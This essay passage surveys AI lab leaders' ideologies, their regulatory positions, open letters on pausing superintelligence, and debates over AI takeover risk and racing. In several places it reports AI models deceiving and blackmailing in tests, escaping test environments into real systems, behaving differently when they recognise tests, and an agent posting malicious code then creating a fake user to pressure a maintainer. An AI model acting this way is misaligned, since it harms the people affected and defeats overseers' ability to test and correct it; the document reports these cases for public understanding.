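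Eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that by 2035 we might have fast connections between brains and computers, and that some people would probably "plug in" while many others went on living in much the same way. In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that he had paid a $10,000 deposit to Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain–computer interfaces. Dazed's *Braaains how OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants to put AI inside our* traces that interest to the 2017 post. On this evidence, Altman is a transhumanist, though by 2025 he was describing connecting brains to computers as an option for some people rather than everyone's future.

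His view of the danger has changed more. In *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he argued for regulation and called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to assume that superhuman machines were impossible or very far off. By December 2025, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he was almost certain that OpenAI would build superintelligence within another decade and had never felt more optimistic about its plans. He still admits serious risks, and in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) mentions models that could help someone create a new pathogen and expects periods when companies and governments will have to solve safety problems together "before proceeding further".

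Altman gives two main reasons for building AI anyway. One is abundance: faster science, cheaper goods and an excellent life for everyone. The other is that society adapts best to a dangerous technology when it arrives in stages, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. He says the company was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and that the worry was misplaced.

Releasing weak systems first is a sensible way to find mistakes that people can fix. It helps much less with a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe, and the fact that GPT-2 was harmless is no evidence about that risk. Altman accepts part of this objection, saying that iterative deployment can't be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

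Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the company's current goals in *Built for broad benefit* (2026): an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. They write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* notes that in October 2025 the company had planned a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI now expects AI to do a significant fraction of its research by then, working with people.

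In 2023 Altman called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement", according to the Wall Street Journal. That November, OpenAI's board, which included people with ties to the movement, dismissed him, then reinstated him five days later. Semafor's *How effective altruism led to a crisis at OpenAI* partly blames the isolation of effective altruist groups for the episode. Altman's statements of April and June 2026 mention neither effective altruism nor longtermism. His argument in them is about the prosperity of people who will be alive fairly soon.

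### Amodei's reasons for building what he fears

Amodei has written one long essay about AI's potential benefits and another about its risks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagined AI compressing a century of medical progress into five or ten years, curing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asked readers to picture 50 million people appearing in a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to act ten times as fast as other people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the second essay a warning to the world.

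Amodei asks what a national security adviser would fear from such a "country of geniuses". It might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to build weapons, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful one could put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth among very few people, and the speed of change might cause unforeseen harms.

Amodei rejects the argument that Yudkowsky and others make for the first of these fears. They reason that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI trained on enough different tasks will learn to seek it, and will eventually take over. Amodei calls this a vague argument that people mistake for proof. In his experience, models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from their training text, rather than pursuing only one narrow goal.

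Amodei finds a more modest argument convincing. Companies can't fully predict or control their models, which have already engaged in deception and blackmail in tests. Some of a model's odd behaviour may be persistent and destructive. For example, it might conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or that it is in a video game and has to defeat the other players. Amodei thinks our odds are good if we act carefully, a view very different from both Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's.

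Amodei justifies building powerful AI by arguing that the recipe is so simple that other companies would soon build it if his didn't, and that authoritarian states would carry on even if every democracy stopped. He also hopes AI will bring medical cures and economic growth. Neither reason depends on longtermism or on any wish to become posthuman, since someone who cared only about people now alive and feared the Chinese government could accept both.

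A weakness of the argument about rivals is that each company that joins the race because of it gives the others another reason to hurry. In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", yet by September he was asking the industry to slow down. New evidence may have changed his mind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published between those two statements, he wrote that AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" after his company's Claude Mythos Preview proved able to find serious weaknesses in other people's software.

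Anthropic distances itself from the effective altruist label. Its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, told Wired in March 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it a bit outdated. But the company's links with effective altruists are closer than that suggests. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge, and in his 2026 policy essay he thanks Nick Beckstead, the longtermist philosopher who once ran Bankman-Fried's foundation, for commenting on a draft. All of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Dario Amodei defends such giving as a duty of the rich and cites the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, so the promise is only weak evidence that he still thinks as an effective altruist.

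His attitude to transhumanism is mixed. He hopes for much longer lives, and says that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but finds their risks disquieting. In the 2024 essay he complained that people discuss radical AI futures in too "sci-fi" a tone, with talk of uploaded minds and space travel. He objected to the style and its cultural baggage, but didn't deny that such things were possible.

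### Musk, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Suleyman

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe". He argued that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity alive because people make the universe more interesting. But an AI that kept people alive out of curiosity might still treat them badly, as scientists may keep mice alive to experiment on them.

Musk used the bootloader metaphor before Altman did. Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces his two best-known posts about it. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that, unfortunately, it was increasingly probable that we were. In April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader", this time without expressing hope or regret. The later post is still a forecast, not evidence that he wants people to disappear. Musk is building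 AI himself despite his worries about it, and his remedy is Neuralink, which he has said could let people keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it.

Hassabis has long described DeepMind's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He, Altman and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cured cancer first. By this account, competition has forced a faster pace than he would have chosen. But two months earlier he had told Wired that AGI should lead to an age in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", beginning in about 2030. This closely resembles what Cosmists hope for, although Hassabis presents it as a result of better science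 and doesn't calculate how many future people it would bring into being.

Zuckerberg says the least about humanity's distant future. His July 2025 letter, "Personal Superintelligence", is a pitch for a consumer product and contains nothing about uploading minds or the welfare of people in a million years. In it he promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own aims, and said his rivals wanted instead to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts. He conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. In 2017 he had called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible".

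Suleyman rejects the posthuman part of the TESCREAL bundle. In November 2025 he announced that Microsoft would build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that remain under human control and are often designed for particular fields such as medicine. He wrote that humans matter more than AI, and rejected the idea of a race to AGI. In 2024 he was already calling for legal, cultural and political controls on AI alongside technical ones.

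Suleyman doesn't fit the TESCREAL thesis well because he wants much of the same technology but shares very little of the ideology. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to want it. If a company can seek superintelligence while rejecting posthumans, then a company doesn't have to want posthumans to join the race, though that desire might still explain why the race began.

| Leader | Changing human beings | The far future or space | Effective altruism |
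|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Favours a merge, now as a choice | Expects space settlement, possibly soon | Calls it deeply flawed |
| Amodei | Hopes for longer lives, uneasy about uploads | Dislikes the science-fiction tone | Early pledger, whose company avoids the label |
| Hassabis | Hopes for longer, healthier lives | Wants to colonise the galaxy | Plays no part in his stated case |
| Musk | Wants to link brains to AI | Wants to settle Mars, and praised longtermism | Praised MacAskill's book but never joined the movement |
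| Zuckerberg | Absent from his 2025 letter | Absent from his 2025 letter | Absent from his 2025 letter |
| Suleyman | Wants humans to stay in charge as humans | Plays little part in his stated case | Plays little part in his stated case |

The leaders' views have more in common in the first two columns than in the last. Altman, Hassabis and Musk all hope for a civilisation in space, and Altman and Musk also want to connect people to machines. None of the six currently presents himself as an effective altruist. Gebru and Torres can reasonably say that transhumanist hopes are common among lab leaders, but the evidence for treating the seven ideologies as one package is much weaker.

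### What a study of executives' writing found

Quotations are easy to cherry-pick, so a more systematic study is useful. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed essays, articles and book chapters by powerful people in AI. The "doctrine" is excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems.

Pérez-Urbina began with 19 people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of leading AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia, partners at four venture capital firms, and Musk and Zuckerberg. He collected 32 texts of at least 750 words published since 2017, then chose two by each of the seven people who had written the most. Those seven were Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that qualified, and Zuckerberg isn't in the final sample either.

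He then labelled individual sentences. Twelve labels covered forms of faith in technology, such as promising a utopia or treating technology as the engine of progress, each with an opposite for sentences that contradicted it. Another ten covered ways of responding to worries about AI, from admitting a risk to dismissing it. Each label carried a weight of one or two, and he counted labels per thousand words so that long texts could be compared with short ones. Each text received two scores:

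adherence = points for the doctrine − points against it

balance = the smaller of those two totals ÷ their sum

Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress, with a weight of two, and four that overvalue efficiency, with a weight of one. Counted per 1,000 words, these add (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points for the doctrine. If the essay's responses to worries add two more, and it has five points against the doctrine, its adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and its balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. Balance ranges from zero, for a completely one-sided essay, to a maximum of 0.5.

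The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the scores varied widely. Andreessen's two pieces were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy opposed the doctrine most strongly. Pérez-Urbina classed Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and a 2024 essay by Suleyman as "Benign Techno-Optimism", his category for writers who combine great hopes with real attention to risk and political solutions. Ten of the 14 texts both promised a near-utopia and presented technology as the driver of progress.

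In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer admitted a risk and then offered something in the doctrine's favour, often a technical fix. The exception was Andreessen, who admitted no risks in his manifesto. Pérez-Urbina considers the pattern insidious because it makes more technology seem the natural answer to any harm technology does.

The scoring rules weaken that conclusion. A technical solution counts as two points for the doctrine, while an admission of risk counts as only one point against it. An engineer who warned that AI systems might deceive their users and then proposed a better test for deception would therefore be scored as a believer in technological supremacy. Most essays about a problem also suggest a solution, and some problems with AI require one that is partly technical.

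Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, but two texts each are poor evidence that anyone's views changed. Altman's two came out about two months apart. One was a newspaper article about competition with authoritarian states, and the other was a blog post about the great advances he expected. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences in score may reflect the audience and the occasion.

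He also notes that 18 of the 19 didn't sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and takes this as a sign that they had broken with the campaign for safety. Yet Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction two months later, so they were evidently willing to warn about AI, though not to stop building it.

The study can show how executives argue in public, but Pérez-Urbina says that his scores don't measure belief, and he suggests interviews to study motives. The scores are even weaker evidence about TESCREAL, because none of his labels covers longtermism or the replacement of humans. He also recommends comparing executives' promises with what their companies do, and their lobbying is a good place to start.

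### Is safety talk a cover for building AGI?

If warnings about AI are a cover in the strong sense, we would expect the companies giving them to oppose laws that would give the warnings practical effect. Andreessen, however, accuses some of these companies of wanting strict laws to keep out competitors. The laws in question are mostly American state laws on the largest AI models.

| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
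|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Says it supports the approach | Backed it before it passed |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Says it supports the approach | Says it helped to pass them |
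| A federal law | Wants a federal agency to test the most capable models | Wants compulsory testing and a government power to block models |

OpenAI's record on regulation is the critics' best evidence. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to plan how to prevent catastrophes. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then he was warning that China might overtake the United States in AI.

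In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. These are mainly transparency laws, which require companies to publish information about how they test for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a full federal system exists. It asks for compulsory federal testing of the most capable models, but not for a power to keep a dangerous model off the market, which was the purpose of the licence Altman proposed in 2023. The company now praises the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund the political network that campaigned against the act's sponsor.

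This is a significant inconsistency, but it doesn't prove that the 2023 warning was a trick. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger or about China, or he may have wanted rules only until they might slow him down. OpenAI replies that fifty different state laws would be worse than one national standard. Although that is a fair argument for a federal law, it is a weak reason to oppose state laws in the years before Congress passes one.

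OpenAI's ideas about the economy have met similar suspicion. In April 2026 its global affairs team published proposals for a world with superintelligence, including public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics saw them as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI described the proposals as a starting point for others to challenge or improve. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* criticises Altman's April principles more sharply. It argues that when Altman says power should belong to the people, he means that everyone should have access to AGI, and that he doesn't propose achieving this through many competing suppliers.

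Anthropic's record fits its warnings better. Amodei says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because nobody knew in 2024 which rules would help. Citing Anthropic's own safety policy, he argues that requirements written too early can take up most of the effort while the real dangers go unnoticed. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. In 2026 he argued that the evidence now justified regulating AI models like aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful ones for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block any with unacceptable risks.

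On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, although Amodei had written that the government should authorise and inspect private ones. Officials could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a much harder test than "unacceptable". The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

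Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and a court hearing could be one of them. Even so, Anthropic was privately asking for less than he had publicly recommended. This supports the charge that the company bargains like other companies, which is milder than the critics' charge. If Anthropic used safety purely as cover, it would hardly have drafted a bill that let the government block its products at all.

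The other leaders don't fit the charge well either. Musk, who often warns about AI, supported SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI. Meta opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, but Zuckerberg has never emphasized the danger of extinction, so he could hardly have used it as cover. The laws that passed also fit Andreessen's theory poorly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they are poorly suited to keeping out small competitors.

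The weaker charge is that even sincere warnings help the companies. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises of AGI attract money because they concern a future too distant and uncertain for anyone to check them. He thinks these promises serve a partly longtermist programme that makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the proper guardians of humanity.

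Some of the promises can be checked. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems able to produce new insights, and AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. Amodei asks for more regulation, so he does not treat it as obsolete. The point about money is stronger, because a leader who warns that a product may soon outthink every Nobel Prize winner is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful.

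Amodei writes that people told him Anthropic would suffer for criticising government policy on AI, but that its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. He offers this as proof that a company can speak honestly without harming its business. It also means that his warnings have not so far required a large financial sacrifice, so they are weaker evidence of his sincerity than they would be if investors had left.

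Companies also have ordinary commercial motives that they seldom mention in their essays. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release an open language model before a competitor did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email later became public through the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced it. One email can't explain a whole company, but this one shows Altman considering how to limit rivals' funding. That is hard to reconcile with his later promise to resist the concentration of power, and it can be explained without transhumanism.

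Gebru and Torres's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is also too broad. OpenAI's policy agenda devotes far more space to children's safety, schools, jobs, deepfakes and electricity bills than to catastrophe, so talk of extinction hasn't displaced every present concern. But the agenda proposes nothing on the pay or working conditions of the people who label data for AI systems, whose treatment was among the paper's main examples of harm.

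## Do safety researchers oppose the race to build AGI?

Many AI safety researchers oppose the race to build AGI, but they disagree about whether governments should stop AGI development, slow it down or leave it to careful companies. A few researchers who know the arguments about extinction well reject them and want AI to automate more work sooner. AI company leaders have also signed some of the same appeals as their critics, which makes it harder to distinguish people who warn about AGI from those who build it.

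### What did the open letters demand, and who signed them?

In the March 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Altman didn't, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little.

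Two months later, Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction. The statement avoided that dispute by not mentioning a pause.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a much stronger appeal. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it (full text in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people had signed at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon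 and several evangelical leaders.

Russell said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The text uses the word "prohibition", but its two conditions make it resemble the rules for new medicines, which nobody may sell until the maker has shown they are safe. Tegmark overstated the public's support when he said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In his institute's poll, 5% supported the current lack of regulation, but the figure that matches the statement is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

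Few people at the leading companies signed the statement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. The institute found no signatories at Meta or xAI. One chief executive, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company z.AI, did sign.

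In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published their own appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, this time with support from their bosses. The 1,171 signatories wrote that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Willison records a later total of 1,324 signatories. Anthropic endorsed the appeal as a company, in a message that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

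| Date | Demand | Lab leaders and senior executives who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause the largest training runs for at least six months | Musk |
| May 2023 | Treat extinction from AI as a global priority | Altman, Hassabis, Dario and Daniela Amodei |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Zhang of z.AI |
| July 2026 | Develop the means to slow automated AI research | Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |

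Lab leaders have mostly signed statements that described a danger or asked for the option of slowing down, but not those that would have required them to stop. Musk is the main exception, but he hadn't yet announced xAI when he signed. The July appeal didn't commit signatories to slowing down, so they could keep training new models.

The signatures therefore show a real difference over policy between Amodei and, say, Russell, but they reveal much less about what either man ultimately hopes for. People who signed the October 2025 statement, such as Bannon and Bengio, need to agree only on the next step. Someone who never wants superintelligence could sign it, and so could someone who longs for superintelligence but thinks nobody yet knows how to build it safely.

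Campaigners have since looked for allies outside the field. Teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and PauseAI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. YouTube creators lead Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* pledge, whose signatories want "a global slowdown through international agreements". In September, during the UN General Assembly, more than 20 organisations signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). These organisations want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that builds better AI, until it can be done safely. They also want governments to give independent auditors real access to companies and set up an authority with the power to enforce the rules.

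### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for an international halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set out the best-known case for stopping altogether in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that engineers adjust a model's billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its motives, and so keep whatever drives happen to produce good scores. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who love ice cream. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict from its training, and almost certain to conflict with ours.

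An AI with odd preferences does limited harm while it is weak. A superintelligent one would take the energy and materials it needed for its own ends, and would kill us as a side effect. It could also stop us from changing its goals, so engineers have to get those goals right beforehand, using methods they can test only on weaker systems. The methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

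If nobody could control a superintelligence, it would make no difference who built it or how good their intentions were. Neither the United States nor China would gain by building it first, so both would have a selfish reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which international inspectors monitor the world's advanced AI chips. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing more efficient training methods, which would let a rule-breaker do more with fewer chips. Countries would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

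The most combative reply is from three founders of Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs with AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and contains almost no evidence from real models. The book's online appendix does list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Claude in a test and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are recognisably human failings, not signs of an alien mind.

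They also reject the comparison of AI training to evolution. Natural selection could change only our genes, which contain nothing that a person learns in a lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child, who usually absorbs the morals of the surrounding culture. If so, developers can expect to get roughly what they train for.

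This weakens the ice-cream analogy, but it doesn't make a humanlike superintelligence safe. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. People with ordinary human motives have often seized power.

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that there is only one try. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can notice and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

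Events in 2026 have given both sides some support. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. This is the kind of survivable failure that Barnett and colleagues predicted. But fixing problems this way works only if tests reveal how a model will behave elsewhere. Models can now recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, as the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. A fix might therefore seem to work in the laboratory but fail outside it.

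### Is racing a bad bet even if AGI can be controlled?

Few governments accept that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, offer an argument that doesn't require them to. They claim that racing is against the interests of every country, including the likely winner, even if it cares only about itself. They find four assumptions behind the opposite view:

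- It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI first will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing or probably will.

People who favour racing often make three more arguments. AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so getting it early would be better. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may need their help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety work too. And once AI speeds up AI research, AGI and the advantage it brings could arrive very quickly.

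Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the choice as a game between two countries. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one of them. The last row applies the same scheme to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

| View | Neither races | Only we race | Only they race | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
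| Yudkowsky and Soares | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because they see at least five routes to catastrophe: an AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls AGI, a war to prevent a rival from getting it, smaller shocks that build up until society collapses, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would deal directly with only the first. The others also need laws and agreements, which take time.

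A race would make safety research less useful too. There is little point in discovering that a model is dangerous if nobody will stop building it for fear of falling behind. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

The value of winning alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate anyone. A decisive advantage may require a very large lead, and a rival falling behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centre.

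Even with the new numbers, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back. It does equally well if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, by 1 to 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on a further claim, that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability *p* if we race and *q* if we don't:

value of racing = 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*

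value of restraint = 3(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 3 − 3*q*

Restraint is better only if it cuts the chance that a rival races by more than a third. If the rival would certainly race against a country that raced, holding back would have to lower that chance to below 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but the calculation shows that their case depends on how much restraint would influence a rival. Someone who thinks China will race whatever America does can accept everything they say about the dangers and still want to race.

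They recommend making restraint worthwhile through international agreements, with inspections and penalties severe enough to discourage cheating. They are less sure about a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which countries would threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to build superintelligence. Such threats could lead to nuclear war, and at best would work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let people build powerful AI without enormous data centres.

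They also wrote in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little and anyone could download many of the best models. By July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were describing "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries. If a race has begun, the case for restraint depends even more on inspections and penalties.

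### Hinton's and Christiano's warnings in November 2026

Hinton opened a lecture series in Toronto that month by admitting that he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become cleverer than people, Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’*. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared a human supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

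Christiano, who gave the main lectures, helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance at roughly even if development continued as fast as possible. One of his examples was a Claude agent that had posted malicious code during a British government safety test. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable.

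A few days later, in an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures suggest about a 30% chance, or more, that superintelligence would seize control soon after it arrived. That is terrifying, but much lower than Yudkowsky's near certainty.

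Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His main argument is that companies may have to slow down suddenly if a powerful model starts to misbehave, but won't dare if an adversary can steal the model and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view.

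A government that wants to beat China could accept this argument, because an American lead is of little use if China can copy the technology. That makes it easier to defend in Washington than Yudkowsky's argument. It also supports a much more limited pause, which would end once the companies had better security.

### Resigning, protesting or staying to build

Several safety researchers have left AI companies over the race, but not all of them have given up on building AGI. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, both resigned in May 2024. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. He then joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Both signed the July 2026 appeal.

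Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the critics who regard talk of extinction as marketing are wrong about those people. He is only one witness, but he had worked at both companies and had no obvious reason to make his former colleagues sound more sincere.

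He said in a post, quoted by The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company's employees had no right to take. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, has stayed at the company, and he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

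The Future of Life Institute, whose founders signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside Amodei, now regards his company, Anthropic, as the worst offender. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark accused Anthropic's executives of warning about extinction in public while racing towards self-improving AI in private. The institute pointed out that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and that Amodei had written in September that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

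The accusation of secrecy is only partly fair. The institute cites a leaked 2023 presentation to investors, but Anthropic itself disclosed the figure about Claude's code in its filing to go public. It is harder for Amodei to explain why a company that doubts whether anyone should do this is doing so much of it. He has already answered that rivals would do it anyway. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, signed the institute's statement, so even people who signed it don't necessarily expect extinction.

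In March 2026, somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for a rally called Stop the AI Race, where Soares spoke. They wanted chief executives to commit to pausing if everyone else did, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A chief executive who sincerely says that only competition prevents a slowdown should lose very little by agreeing, provided that someone can check whether the others have stopped.

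### How many researchers want to slow down?

Petitions can't be used to tell whether safety researchers oppose the race to build AGI, because nobody knows how many people saw them and decided not to sign. The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, who in 2023 contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

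In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster, so AI researchers as a whole were not calling for a slowdown.

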